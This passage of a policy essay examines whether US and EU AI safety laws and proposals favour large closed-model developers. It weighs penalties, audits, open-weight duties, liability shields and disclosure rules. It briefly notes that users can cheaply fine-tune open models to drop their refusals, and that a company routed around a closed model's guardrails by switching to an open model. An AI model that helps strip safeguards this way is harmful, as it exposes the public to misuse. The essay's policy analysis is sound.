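The cost argument is weak when applied to the laws that have passed. California, New York and Illinois all exempt smaller companies from the expensive duties, and the paperwork costs very little compared with training a frontier model. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have spared most smaller companies too. When Amodei endorsed SB 53, he told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition" (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed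 1st Attempt*).

Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute how well these exemptions protect them. Their case is stronger as a prediction about future rules than as a description of current ones. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to favour established companies, for much the same reasons Stigler gave, and that agencies then find the rules slow and legally risky to update. He would rather leave most new harms to general law, such as negligence and fraud law. His argument gives start-ups a reason to worry about where thresholds will be in ten years, but it concerns technology law in general and doesn't show that a $500 million exemption will disappear.

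In August 2026 Amodei replied to Baker in a long post, writing that Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed frontier companies down and gave smaller competitors an advantage. In the argument that followed, Sacks raised a different concern, which was delay. He warned that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences, with long queues of models awaiting approval. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei, comparing AI to San Francisco's restaurants, which face plenty of regulation and still number more than 3,000. But the comparison does little to answer the concern about queues, since a restaurant doesn't have to get each new dish approved.

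Start-ups could also face a cost that no exemption removes. Many adapt a large model that somebody else has published instead of training their own. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year to run an open-weight model on rented chips. If a rule stopped developers from publishing models that good, and the nearest closed model cost three times as much, the company would pay an extra $2 million a year even though it had no legal duties itself. Nearly 200 start-ups asked the White House in July 2026 not to restrict open models, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. They have reason to fear this cost only if safety rules would stop open release.

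### Duties that the developer of a published model can't meet

Both sides agree that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that a developer can't withdraw the weights after release. Users can also train these models to stop refusing dangerous requests, often quite cheaply. The companies that defended open weights in July 2026 conceded in their letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

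But safety laws contain many different duties, and an open-weight developer can meet most of them.

| Duty | Can a developer meet it after publishing the weights? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and test results | Yes | SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, for incidents it hears about | The same laws, and the EU's AI Act |
| Shut down the copies it controls | Yes | SB 1047 in its final form |
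| Take reasonable care that modified copies don't cause a catastrophe | Partly, by testing before release what happens when someone removes the safeguards | SB 1047 in its final form |
| Recall the model, or restrict access to it | Only by closing its own service and download page | The EU's AI Act, and Anthropic's proposed framework |
| Shut down every copy in the world | No | No law so far, though some critics read SB 1047 this way |

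Most of the argument about shutdowns began with SB 1047. As Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the bill required developers to be able to shut down a model and all its copies and derivatives. Open-source developers feared that this included copies on other people's computers. Over the following months, Wiener narrowed the requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Developers who published a model's weights would then not have had to be able to shut down the copies other people downloaded.

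Some critics kept attacking the older version of the bill. In August 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on open models that might later be deleted. By then, the bill did not require Meta to be able to delete other people's copies of Llama.

The final bill did create a harder problem for open-weight developers, who had to take reasonable care that neither the original model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing catastrophic harm. Responsibility passed to a customer who fine-tuned the model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that. Meta would therefore have had to consider, before releasing Llama, what someone could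 do with it after removing its protections, while OpenAI could rely on its own filters staying in place. Meta's complaint that the bill made it answer for other people's actions was fair on this point, though "reasonable care" is a much weaker requirement than preventing every misuse.

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open-source developers. A company that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require companies with very many users to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence has done.

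The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers owe the heavier duties however openly they license them. One of these duties is to protect the model against theft. That would be absurd for published weights, so the EU's code of practice ends the security commitment when the developer publishes them. The act's preamble acknowledges that compliance measures may be harder to implement after an open-source release. Yet the act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. With an open-weight model, that could remove the official download but not the copies people already had.

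American legislators took up shutdown requirements again in July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make covered companies maintain the technical ability to shut down their models. It exempts models offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue from a model, and few developers earn that much from a model they give away. The article also reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill lists how a company makes its weights available among the factors for the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider, so open-weight developers would depend heavily on the department's rules.

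Lieu hasn't presented the bill as a measure against open models. In August he said that closed-weight models were the ones already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### What a power to block releases would do

A rule can favour closed models even if an open-weight developer can comply with all of it. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and testers find that either model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The first company keeps its weights private, filters requests about viruses and closes the accounts of people who try to get round the filter. The second publishes its weights with the same filter, which anyone can delete. A regulator that asks both companies how much risk remains after safeguards might approve the closed model and block the open one.

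Anthropic (2026) proposed a test of this kind in its Advanced AI Framework that June. Under one of its options, an agency could act if an evaluation found that a company's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, make it restrict access to models already in use. An open-weight developer can't restrict access to a model it has already released, which gives the agency another reason to be cautious. If there is a 2% chance that the testers have missed something and the danger becomes obvious after a month, a closed developer can limit the public's exposure to that month, while an open developer can't withdraw the model at all.

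The government has already shown how quickly it can get a closed model withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, which had launched three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it turned both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The next day the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that no government could turn off in the same way.

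Anthropic called the order disproportionate because other models on the market had much the same capability. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records. Open-weight developers could make the same objection. If an equally dangerous model can already be downloaded, blocking another greatly benefits companies that sell closed models while doing little for public safety.

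So a power to block releases could limit how capable open-weight models may be without banning them altogether. Closed developers would go on selling models above that limit. The limit might rise if society got better at defending itself, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, or if researchers found safeguards that users couldn't remove. Amodei has cited promising work on this, some of it by Anthropic. Without such progress, the gap between the best legal open-weight model and the best closed one would keep growing.

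Anthropic's framework also takes the developer's size into account. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A small company that published a very capable model would therefore be exempt. A month later, Amodei called for mandatory tests of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". If he meant this literally, the small company would need to pass the tests too. The exemption is a good answer to the cost argument, but it leaves some very capable models uncovered, and covering them would bring back part of what worries the critics. Amodei would exempt start-ups' and universities' less capable models, but that doesn't help a start-up whose model is near the frontier.

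### The July 2026 letter

The argument grew much more intense when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the price. American officials began to discuss banning Chinese models or imposing sanctions on their developers. Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, or training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5.

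Twenty-five companies and organisations published their letter to policymakers on 24 July. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked it not to treat distillation in general as theft, though they accepted that unlawful copying from closed models needed targeted rules.

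Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) prints the same letter with a list of signatories that had grown to more than 270 by 3 August.

| Company | What it sells or does | When it signed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Dell | Chips and servers that run anyone's models | 24 July |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing, including access to OpenAI's models | 24 July |
| Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI, Reflection | Develop models and publish weights | 24 July |
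| Hugging Face | Hosts models for others to download | 24 July |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Emergence Capital | Invest in start-ups | 24 July |
| Google, OpenAI | Sell access to mostly closed models | 25–26 July |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Not by 27 July, and not on the 3 August list |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) observed that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That overlooks Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, but the pattern generally holds. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and investors in start-ups want those companies to have cheap models. The letter never mentions what its signatories would earn from open weights.

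Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's source of revenue helps to predict its position. OpenAI and Google don't fit that theory well, since they signed within days although both would gain from a ban on their cheapest competitors. Perhaps they valued the principle, or didn't want to join Anthropic, which was the only large holdout that Monday. Sacks wrote that the rest of the industry should watch Anthropic "like a hawk", and the investor Bill Gurley thought it was protecting its business. Signing also committed OpenAI and Google to very little. The letter doesn't oppose a particular bill or define a premature restriction, so a company could sign it and still support compulsory tests for open models.

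In his reply, published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights help competition and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

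Both claims and the opposite view deserve some doubt. The signatories could point to Hugging Face, which tried to analyse the July break-in with a commercial closed model, but the model's safety guardrails blocked the work. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2 instead. But a closed developer could solve this problem by giving trusted defenders special access, as Anthropic already does for some organisations.

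Biology may be different from hacking. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of learning about it. Amodei fears that an AI model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. If he is right, wide access to a model could be good for computer security but terrible for biosecurity, so we couldn't decide what to do from a general claim about openness.

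### The warnings about Chinese models

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models in the days before the letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted open models within a national framework, but didn't explain how that would work. Its spokesperson added that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". OpenAI also publishes an open-weight model.

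Amodei warns of two dangers, and open weights matter to only one of them. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He admits that whether China publishes its models makes no difference to this danger, and thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse a powerful model, and thinks open weights from any country may make this more likely.

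A ban on Chinese models would do little about either danger. As Amodei put it, bad actors "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", so stopping a bank in Ohio from using Kimi K3 wouldn't stop a terrorist from downloading it. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Coming from the head of a company that would benefit, that admission counts against the claim that Anthropic simply wants its competitors outlawed.

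Anthropic does want other measures that would make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. Besides safety tests, Amodei called for tighter controls on chips going to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic has a direct grievance about distillation. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned* reports that the company told a Senate committee that Alibaba carried out the "largest known distillation attack" on its Claude model. But Amodei was already asking for chip controls in 2023, before Chinese open-weight models were serious competitors.

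The critics' best practical point is that American law can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's weights. If the United States blocked its own developers from releasing models above a certain capability and China didn't, Meta and Reflection would lose the market for the best open-weight models to companies like Moonshot, and criminals would still have the Chinese models. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons because it would be in danger too. Until that happens, a national limit on open weights would impose its full cost on American open-weight developers while providing only part of the intended protection.

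In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about hacking credible. But it thinks limiting access might favour large AI companies and wouldn't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

### What is left of the charge

The structural argument holds up best of the three, but critics often overstate it. SB 53 doesn't ban open weights, SB 1047 in its final form didn't require developers to shut down other people's copies, and the EU's AI Act lets companies publish even models with systemic risk if they manage the risk first. The argument does apply to duties to recall a released model, to shut down every copy, or to show that safeguards will keep working when users can remove them. A law that relied on such duties could stop the release of the most capable open-weight models even if its wording treated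 all developers the same.

Even then, it is capture only if the public loses by it, and a limit on open weights might serve the public if models above the limit could help someone start a pandemic. It would look much more like capture if the regulator let closed developers take equally large risks, or blocked an open-weight model that was no more dangerous than those already widely downloaded. Judging this requires testing the models, not examining a company's motives. Anthropic is asking for such tests, and OpenAI has also supported them.

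A legal ceiling on free competitors would change the politics of AI regulation. It could be worth billions to closed developers, who get hardly any protection worth defending from paperwork. But Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and much of the software industry would have a strong reason to get rid of it.

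## Do rules that the developers accept still restrict them?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against it. A year later he signed SB 53, which OpenAI had also opposed but welcomed once it was law. Developers may accept a safety law because they now agree with it, or because it requires little that they don't already do. If the second reason is the usual one, most of the rules that developers are willing to defend will barely restrict them.

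Four questions help to tell whether a rule is hollow:

1. Does the rule stop or delay anything that the company would otherwise do?
2. Who writes the standard that the company has to meet?
3. Who checks whether the company has met it?
4. How large is the penalty compared with the company's revenue?

A rule can do badly on one of these questions and still work. For example, the fine for a dirty restaurant kitchen may be small, but owners take hygiene inspections seriously if the inspector can close the restaurant the same day. The first question matters most and is the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the rule.

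### How large the penalties are

OpenAI told investors in 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, or about $95,000 a minute. The table compares that figure with the highest penalties in four AI laws and bills. SB 1047 tied its penalty to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so that row uses a hypothetical cost of $1 billion.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Share of OpenAI's yearly revenue | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
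|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| SB 1047, first violation | 10% of computing cost, here $100 million | 0.2% | 18 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

Suppose a company could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a month of the testing it promised in its safety framework. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. California's attorney general would have to prove 100 separate violations to take away the profit. Under the EU's maximum, a 7% chance of a $1.5 billion fine would be enough to outweigh the profit.

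Fines aren't the only consequence of breaking the law, though. Customers might leave a company that broke a public safety promise, and Anthropic, whose shares now trade on the stock market, could face lawsuits from investors it had misled. The European figure is a maximum, and the Commission has to keep any fine proportionate to the violation. But a fine that OpenAI earns back in 11 minutes adds almost nothing to the pressure from customers and investors.

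### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Wiener introduced both bills. Both relied on safety plans that the developers would write themselves, but their other requirements differed.

| Duty | SB 1047 in its final form | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Only if the company's own plan says so |
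| Be able to shut down the copies it controls | Yes | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes, from 2026 | No, but it must state how far outside evaluators took part |
| Report safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, mainly employees in safety roles |
| Send the state summaries of risks from models in internal use | No | Yes |
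| Cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | Yes | No |

The second row matters most. If a company's tests suggested that its new model could help an amateur attack a power grid, the state could have argued under SB 1047 that releasing the model was illegal, whatever the company's plan said. Under SB 53, the release itself would break the law only if the company had promised to hold such a model back. The company can also change its promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

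SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk would have been weaker in practice than it sounds. The developer would have judged first what counted as an unreasonable risk, and legislators had already limited the state's power to sue developers before any harm occurred. In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, the AI Now Institute complains that the industry fought even this "narrow regulatory intervention", which it describes as basic documentation and review for a small class of models. That description fits most of the bill but leaves out the ban.

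Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing SB 1047. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard for whether it was used in a high-risk setting. But SB 53 also uses training size to decide which developers it covers, and it differs from SB 1047 mainly in the duties it imposes.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies also weakened SB 53. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. SB 53 does poorly on the four tests. It sets no waiting period, the companies write the standard, nobody outside has to check their work, and the penalty is tiny. But it does make a company's published promise legally binding until the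 company changes it, and it gives the state some information about models that the public can't yet use.

### What changed in New York

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As a condition of signing the bill, Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties modelled on SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

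New York's law still goes further than California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The amendments also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. New York may therefore administer its law more strictly, though the law doesn't give officials the power to stop a release.

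The California and New York legislatures both passed a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, but each state's governor blocked it. Anthropic cautiously supported California's bill, SB 1047, with the ban in it, so at least one frontier developer could accept such a rule. OpenAI endorsed New York's law only in its amended form.

### Auditors that nobody has to hire

California tried to settle who checks developers' compliance by passing SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

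Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to get an audit. AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law must register with the state, keep the records for ten years and follow rules on independence. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest likely to affect their judgement. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the past 12 months.

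SB 813 creates a higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations, which a company may hire to assess its safety. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the system "voluntary" and "flexible" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. In the version before the legislature in July, a seven-member commission would have written the standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), two members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI, and the others from universities, civil society, labour, the accountancy board and the attorney general's office. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made a company liable. The version Newsom signed put the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of the framework.

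So the two laws do better than SB 53 on who writes the standard and who checks compliance, but a company can avoid both laws by not asking for an audit. Technology trade associations still opposed them. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance objected to a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. An association has little reason to fight a law that will never affect its members, so the Alliance's opposition suggests it expected audits to become compulsory or customers to start demanding them. Nine days after the signing, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing verification organisations inside frontier companies.

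Even a compulsory audit may not reveal much if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this with factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors paid by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. The economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that somebody might recheck their readings. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution. AB 1405's independence rules cover some of the same problems, but without a central fund or something like it, auditors would still want the company to hire them again.

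### The White House accord and a self-regulator

The White House accord of September 2026 fails all four tests as a legal restriction. Because it is voluntary, a company that disliked an outside auditor's findings could stop the audits without breaking any law. AP notes that the accord does not rule out later regulation, and that President Trump has encouraged the industry's "self-policing". Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts the White House meeting with the bills then awaiting Newsom's decision, and says the executives endorsed self-regulation over government oversight.

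Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a more substantial proposal that summer, for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

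FINRA can fine and expel brokers, and a firm that loses its membership generally can't sell shares to the public. Those powers come from the government. Congress wrote the securities laws that FINRA enforces, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and supervises its work. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote a former Treasury official who thinks self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework". Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under the commission's supervision.

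Without similar backing, an AI version could only expel a developer, and the developer could go on selling its models. If Congress made membership compulsory and let a public agency overrule the body, Hassabis's proposal could restrict developers more than any American law does now. We can't tell from Altman's and Musk's praise which version they would accept.

A leaked bill that Anthropic drafted and shared with lawmakers raises the same difficulty. As Ramzanali and Lenhart describe it, the bill would displace state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Critics also doubted that any model would ever meet the bill's conditions for being blocked. The bill conflicts with Amodei's public view that federal law should mainly be a floor, and Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. Ramzanali and Lenhart want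 Congress to create a new technology regulator, so they have their own reasons to find the draft inadequate.

A power to block models may do little to restrict developers if the conditions for using it are too strict. For example, if an agency had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it couldn't stop a model that had a 10% chance of causing one. A developer that supported such a law could still truthfully say that it supported allowing the government to block dangerous models.

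### Protection from lawsuits

A law can leave the public worse off than no new law if developers get protection from lawsuits in return for accepting it. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in the spring of 2026, would have protected a frontier developer from liability when its model contributed to a disaster, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety plan and a transparency report. The protection would have covered a careless developer, but not one that caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

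Developers don't all want the same protection. Anthropic opposed the bill, in line with what Amodei later wrote about liability in his November essay.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a company's model causes $10 billion of damage for which a court would hold the company responsible. The company's expected cost is $100 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would save it $50 million a year, so it would gain by paying $30 million a year for the precaution. But if the company could get complete protection from liability by spending $700,000 on documents to publish, the precaution would save it nothing, and the public would have the documents but still face the full 1% risk each year.

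SB 813 began with a similar idea. Under the version Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, a developer certified by a private body could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The later version dropped this automatic defence, but according to Mondaq's account of the auditor laws, an audit can still help a company reduce its liability. That is reasonable if courts treat the audit as one piece of evidence about how careful the company was. It would be more worrying if they began to treat a passed audit as conclusive.

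### Experts feared weak rules more than moats

People who warn of capture in AI usually mean that large companies will get strict rules passed to keep out competitors. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a wider definition. They count a policy as captured if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. By this definition, companies can capture policy by weakening a law or by preventing one from passing.

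Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. Most of the experts worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict ones that protected incumbents. They mentioned companies writing exemptions into binding laws, limiting regulation to self-regulation, and shifting duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them. Experts mentioned competition as an industry aim in only three interviews. One economist said that regulatory barriers to entry mattered little compared with "billion-dollar training runs", which is consistent with the compliance costs under SB 53.

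A former congressional staff member suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law. They could then avoid new spending while forcing competitors to meet the same standard. SB 53 later fit this description quite well, except that it exempts most of the smaller competitors.

| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by steering attention to some risks and away from others | 15 |
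| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Funding or promoting academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They also disagreed about what the public interest required, naming 14 different goals for AI regulation. An expert who cared most about innovation and one who cared most about safety could look at the same weak law and disagree about whether capture had occurred.

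Wei and colleagues interviewed nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and they found some participants through people they knew. The interviews also took place before either SB 1047 or SB 53 had reached the governor. They record what informed outsiders feared, which is useful because those fears were so different from the open-source critics', but they can't show how often the industry got the policies it wanted.

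*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a theoretical paper, models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation. This could happen if the developer does less safety work because it knows the second company will have to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance together in the model. Nobody has tested the prediction on real companies, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all lobbied in Europe to move duties from developers to the companies that adapt their systems.

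### How legal duties become paperwork

A law can have little effect even if it has no loopholes. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without spelling out how employers should comply. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers then recommended to other employers as the way to follow the law. Edelman's 1992 survey of 346 organisations examined how such structures spread. She argued that the structures let employers show respect for the law while keeping much of their control over hiring and pay.

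She and several colleagues later examined more than 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly accepted the existence of these structures as a sign that an employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether the structures worked, which in effect let employers help decide what the law meant.

California built SB 53 around safety frameworks, which frontier developers had already invented. An auditor may now check whether a company followed its framework, and a court may later treat a clean audit as evidence that the company was careful. Everyone involved can act honestly and competently without anyone asking whether the framework was strict enough.

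The paperwork Edelman describes can still be useful. A complaint procedure can help a worker even if the employer created it to impress a judge. But civil rights law also let workers sue their employers, whereas only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. Fewer people can therefore challenge ineffective paperwork under the AI law.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes a related argument about safety testing. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs more safeguards. But they also say that the science of testing is too young for detailed laws, so governments should fund more research and rely on voluntary commitments in the meantime. Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047 called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

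The two claims can both be true. A doctor may trust a new test enough to use it on patients without wanting Parliament to set the passing score. Yew and Judge accept that safety techniques may work as companies claim, and their evidence is public documents, which can't establish why a company took a position. In 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing, so he no longer makes the argument in this form. Yew and Judge's warning applies better to a company that calls the science immature year after year while relying on it to release more capable models.

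The broadest recent study of industry influence is harder to use. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 ways companies and governments can cause capture, from lobbying and private meetings to "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of safety without doing much about it. They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, just ahead of complaints about red tape.

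Birhane and colleagues say that those totals don't show how much capture there is. They took 25 of the 100 articles from a collection they had assembled because the articles concerned capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of that group but in only 3% of the other 75, which came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two researchers labelled each article separately, and before they discussed their answers, their labels matched exactly for 21 of the 100. The list is a good guide to what one might look for in a bill's history, but the study doesn't examine whether a particular tactic changed the bill.

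### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of laws like SB 53 can accept much of this criticism and still want the laws. Officials can't write a sensible limit on dangerous models without knowing what the models can do, and most of that knowledge is inside the companies. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they trained and tested them. Developers would not have to meet any safety standard, but the register would give officials the expertise and evidence to decide whether to require more.

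Even so, Hadfield's register would have more force than SB 53. Businesses would face penalties for buying access to an unregistered model, so the government could take a dangerous model off the legal market by suspending its registration. New York has a small part of this system. Large developers must file statements identifying themselves, but their customers don't have to check those statements.

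US drug law shows how a limited rule can become stricter. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was mainly about honest labels, and companies could sell new drugs without showing that they were safe. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed more than 100 people. Federal officials could seize the product only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol. The next year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies around the world, Congress also required companies to show that their drugs worked. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol much faster, within three years.

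The 1906 law helped because it had already put in place officials who understood the drug trade and had some legal power to act. But Congress passed the stronger law only 32 years later, after a mass poisoning. Other weak rules have not been strengthened. Since 1994 American companies have generally been able to sell dietary supplements without government approval, and Congress has not extended the system for medicines to supplements.

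Incident reports are probably the most useful kind of disclosure, because officials can learn from them about dangers they didn't know to ask about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* makes this argument for the European rules, but points out that the reports' usefulness depends on what the law counts as a serious incident. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, didn't trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, so people learned about the most important AI safety incident of the year only because the companies chose to tell them.

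The gap led to proposals for a stricter law. OpenAI asked California to cover such break-ins, Newsom sped up the auditor laws, and his November recommendations included a shutdown duty. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory. These steps would probably have been harder without existing state laws to build on. But although SB 53 gave lawmakers a text to amend, it didn't provide the evidence for amending it, so the episode only partly supports the case for disclosure.

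### What to look for under SB 53

From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of incident reports, and its attorney general must publish summaries of whistleblower reports. These should help show whether the law is producing evidence that officials wouldn't otherwise have had.

| What to look at | What would suggest a base for stricter rules | What would suggest a hollow rule |
|---|---|---|
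| Incident summaries | Serious incidents that the companies had not announced | Only incidents that were already in the news |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report dangers and the state investigates | Employees go to journalists because the state does nothing |
| Releases | A company delays a model to keep a promise in its framework | A company rewrites the promise just before releasing the model |
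| Enforcement | The attorney general acts when a company breaks its framework | Well-supported complaints get no response |
| Legislation | Legislators use the reports to add or correct duties | The duties stay the same while the models become more dangerous |

The law allowed an outside group, the Midas Project, to argue in an early complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex that breaking a published commitment was illegal as well as embarrassing. If the attorney general looked into such complaints and explained the results, companies would learn how seriously to take their own frameworks, even if the fines were small.

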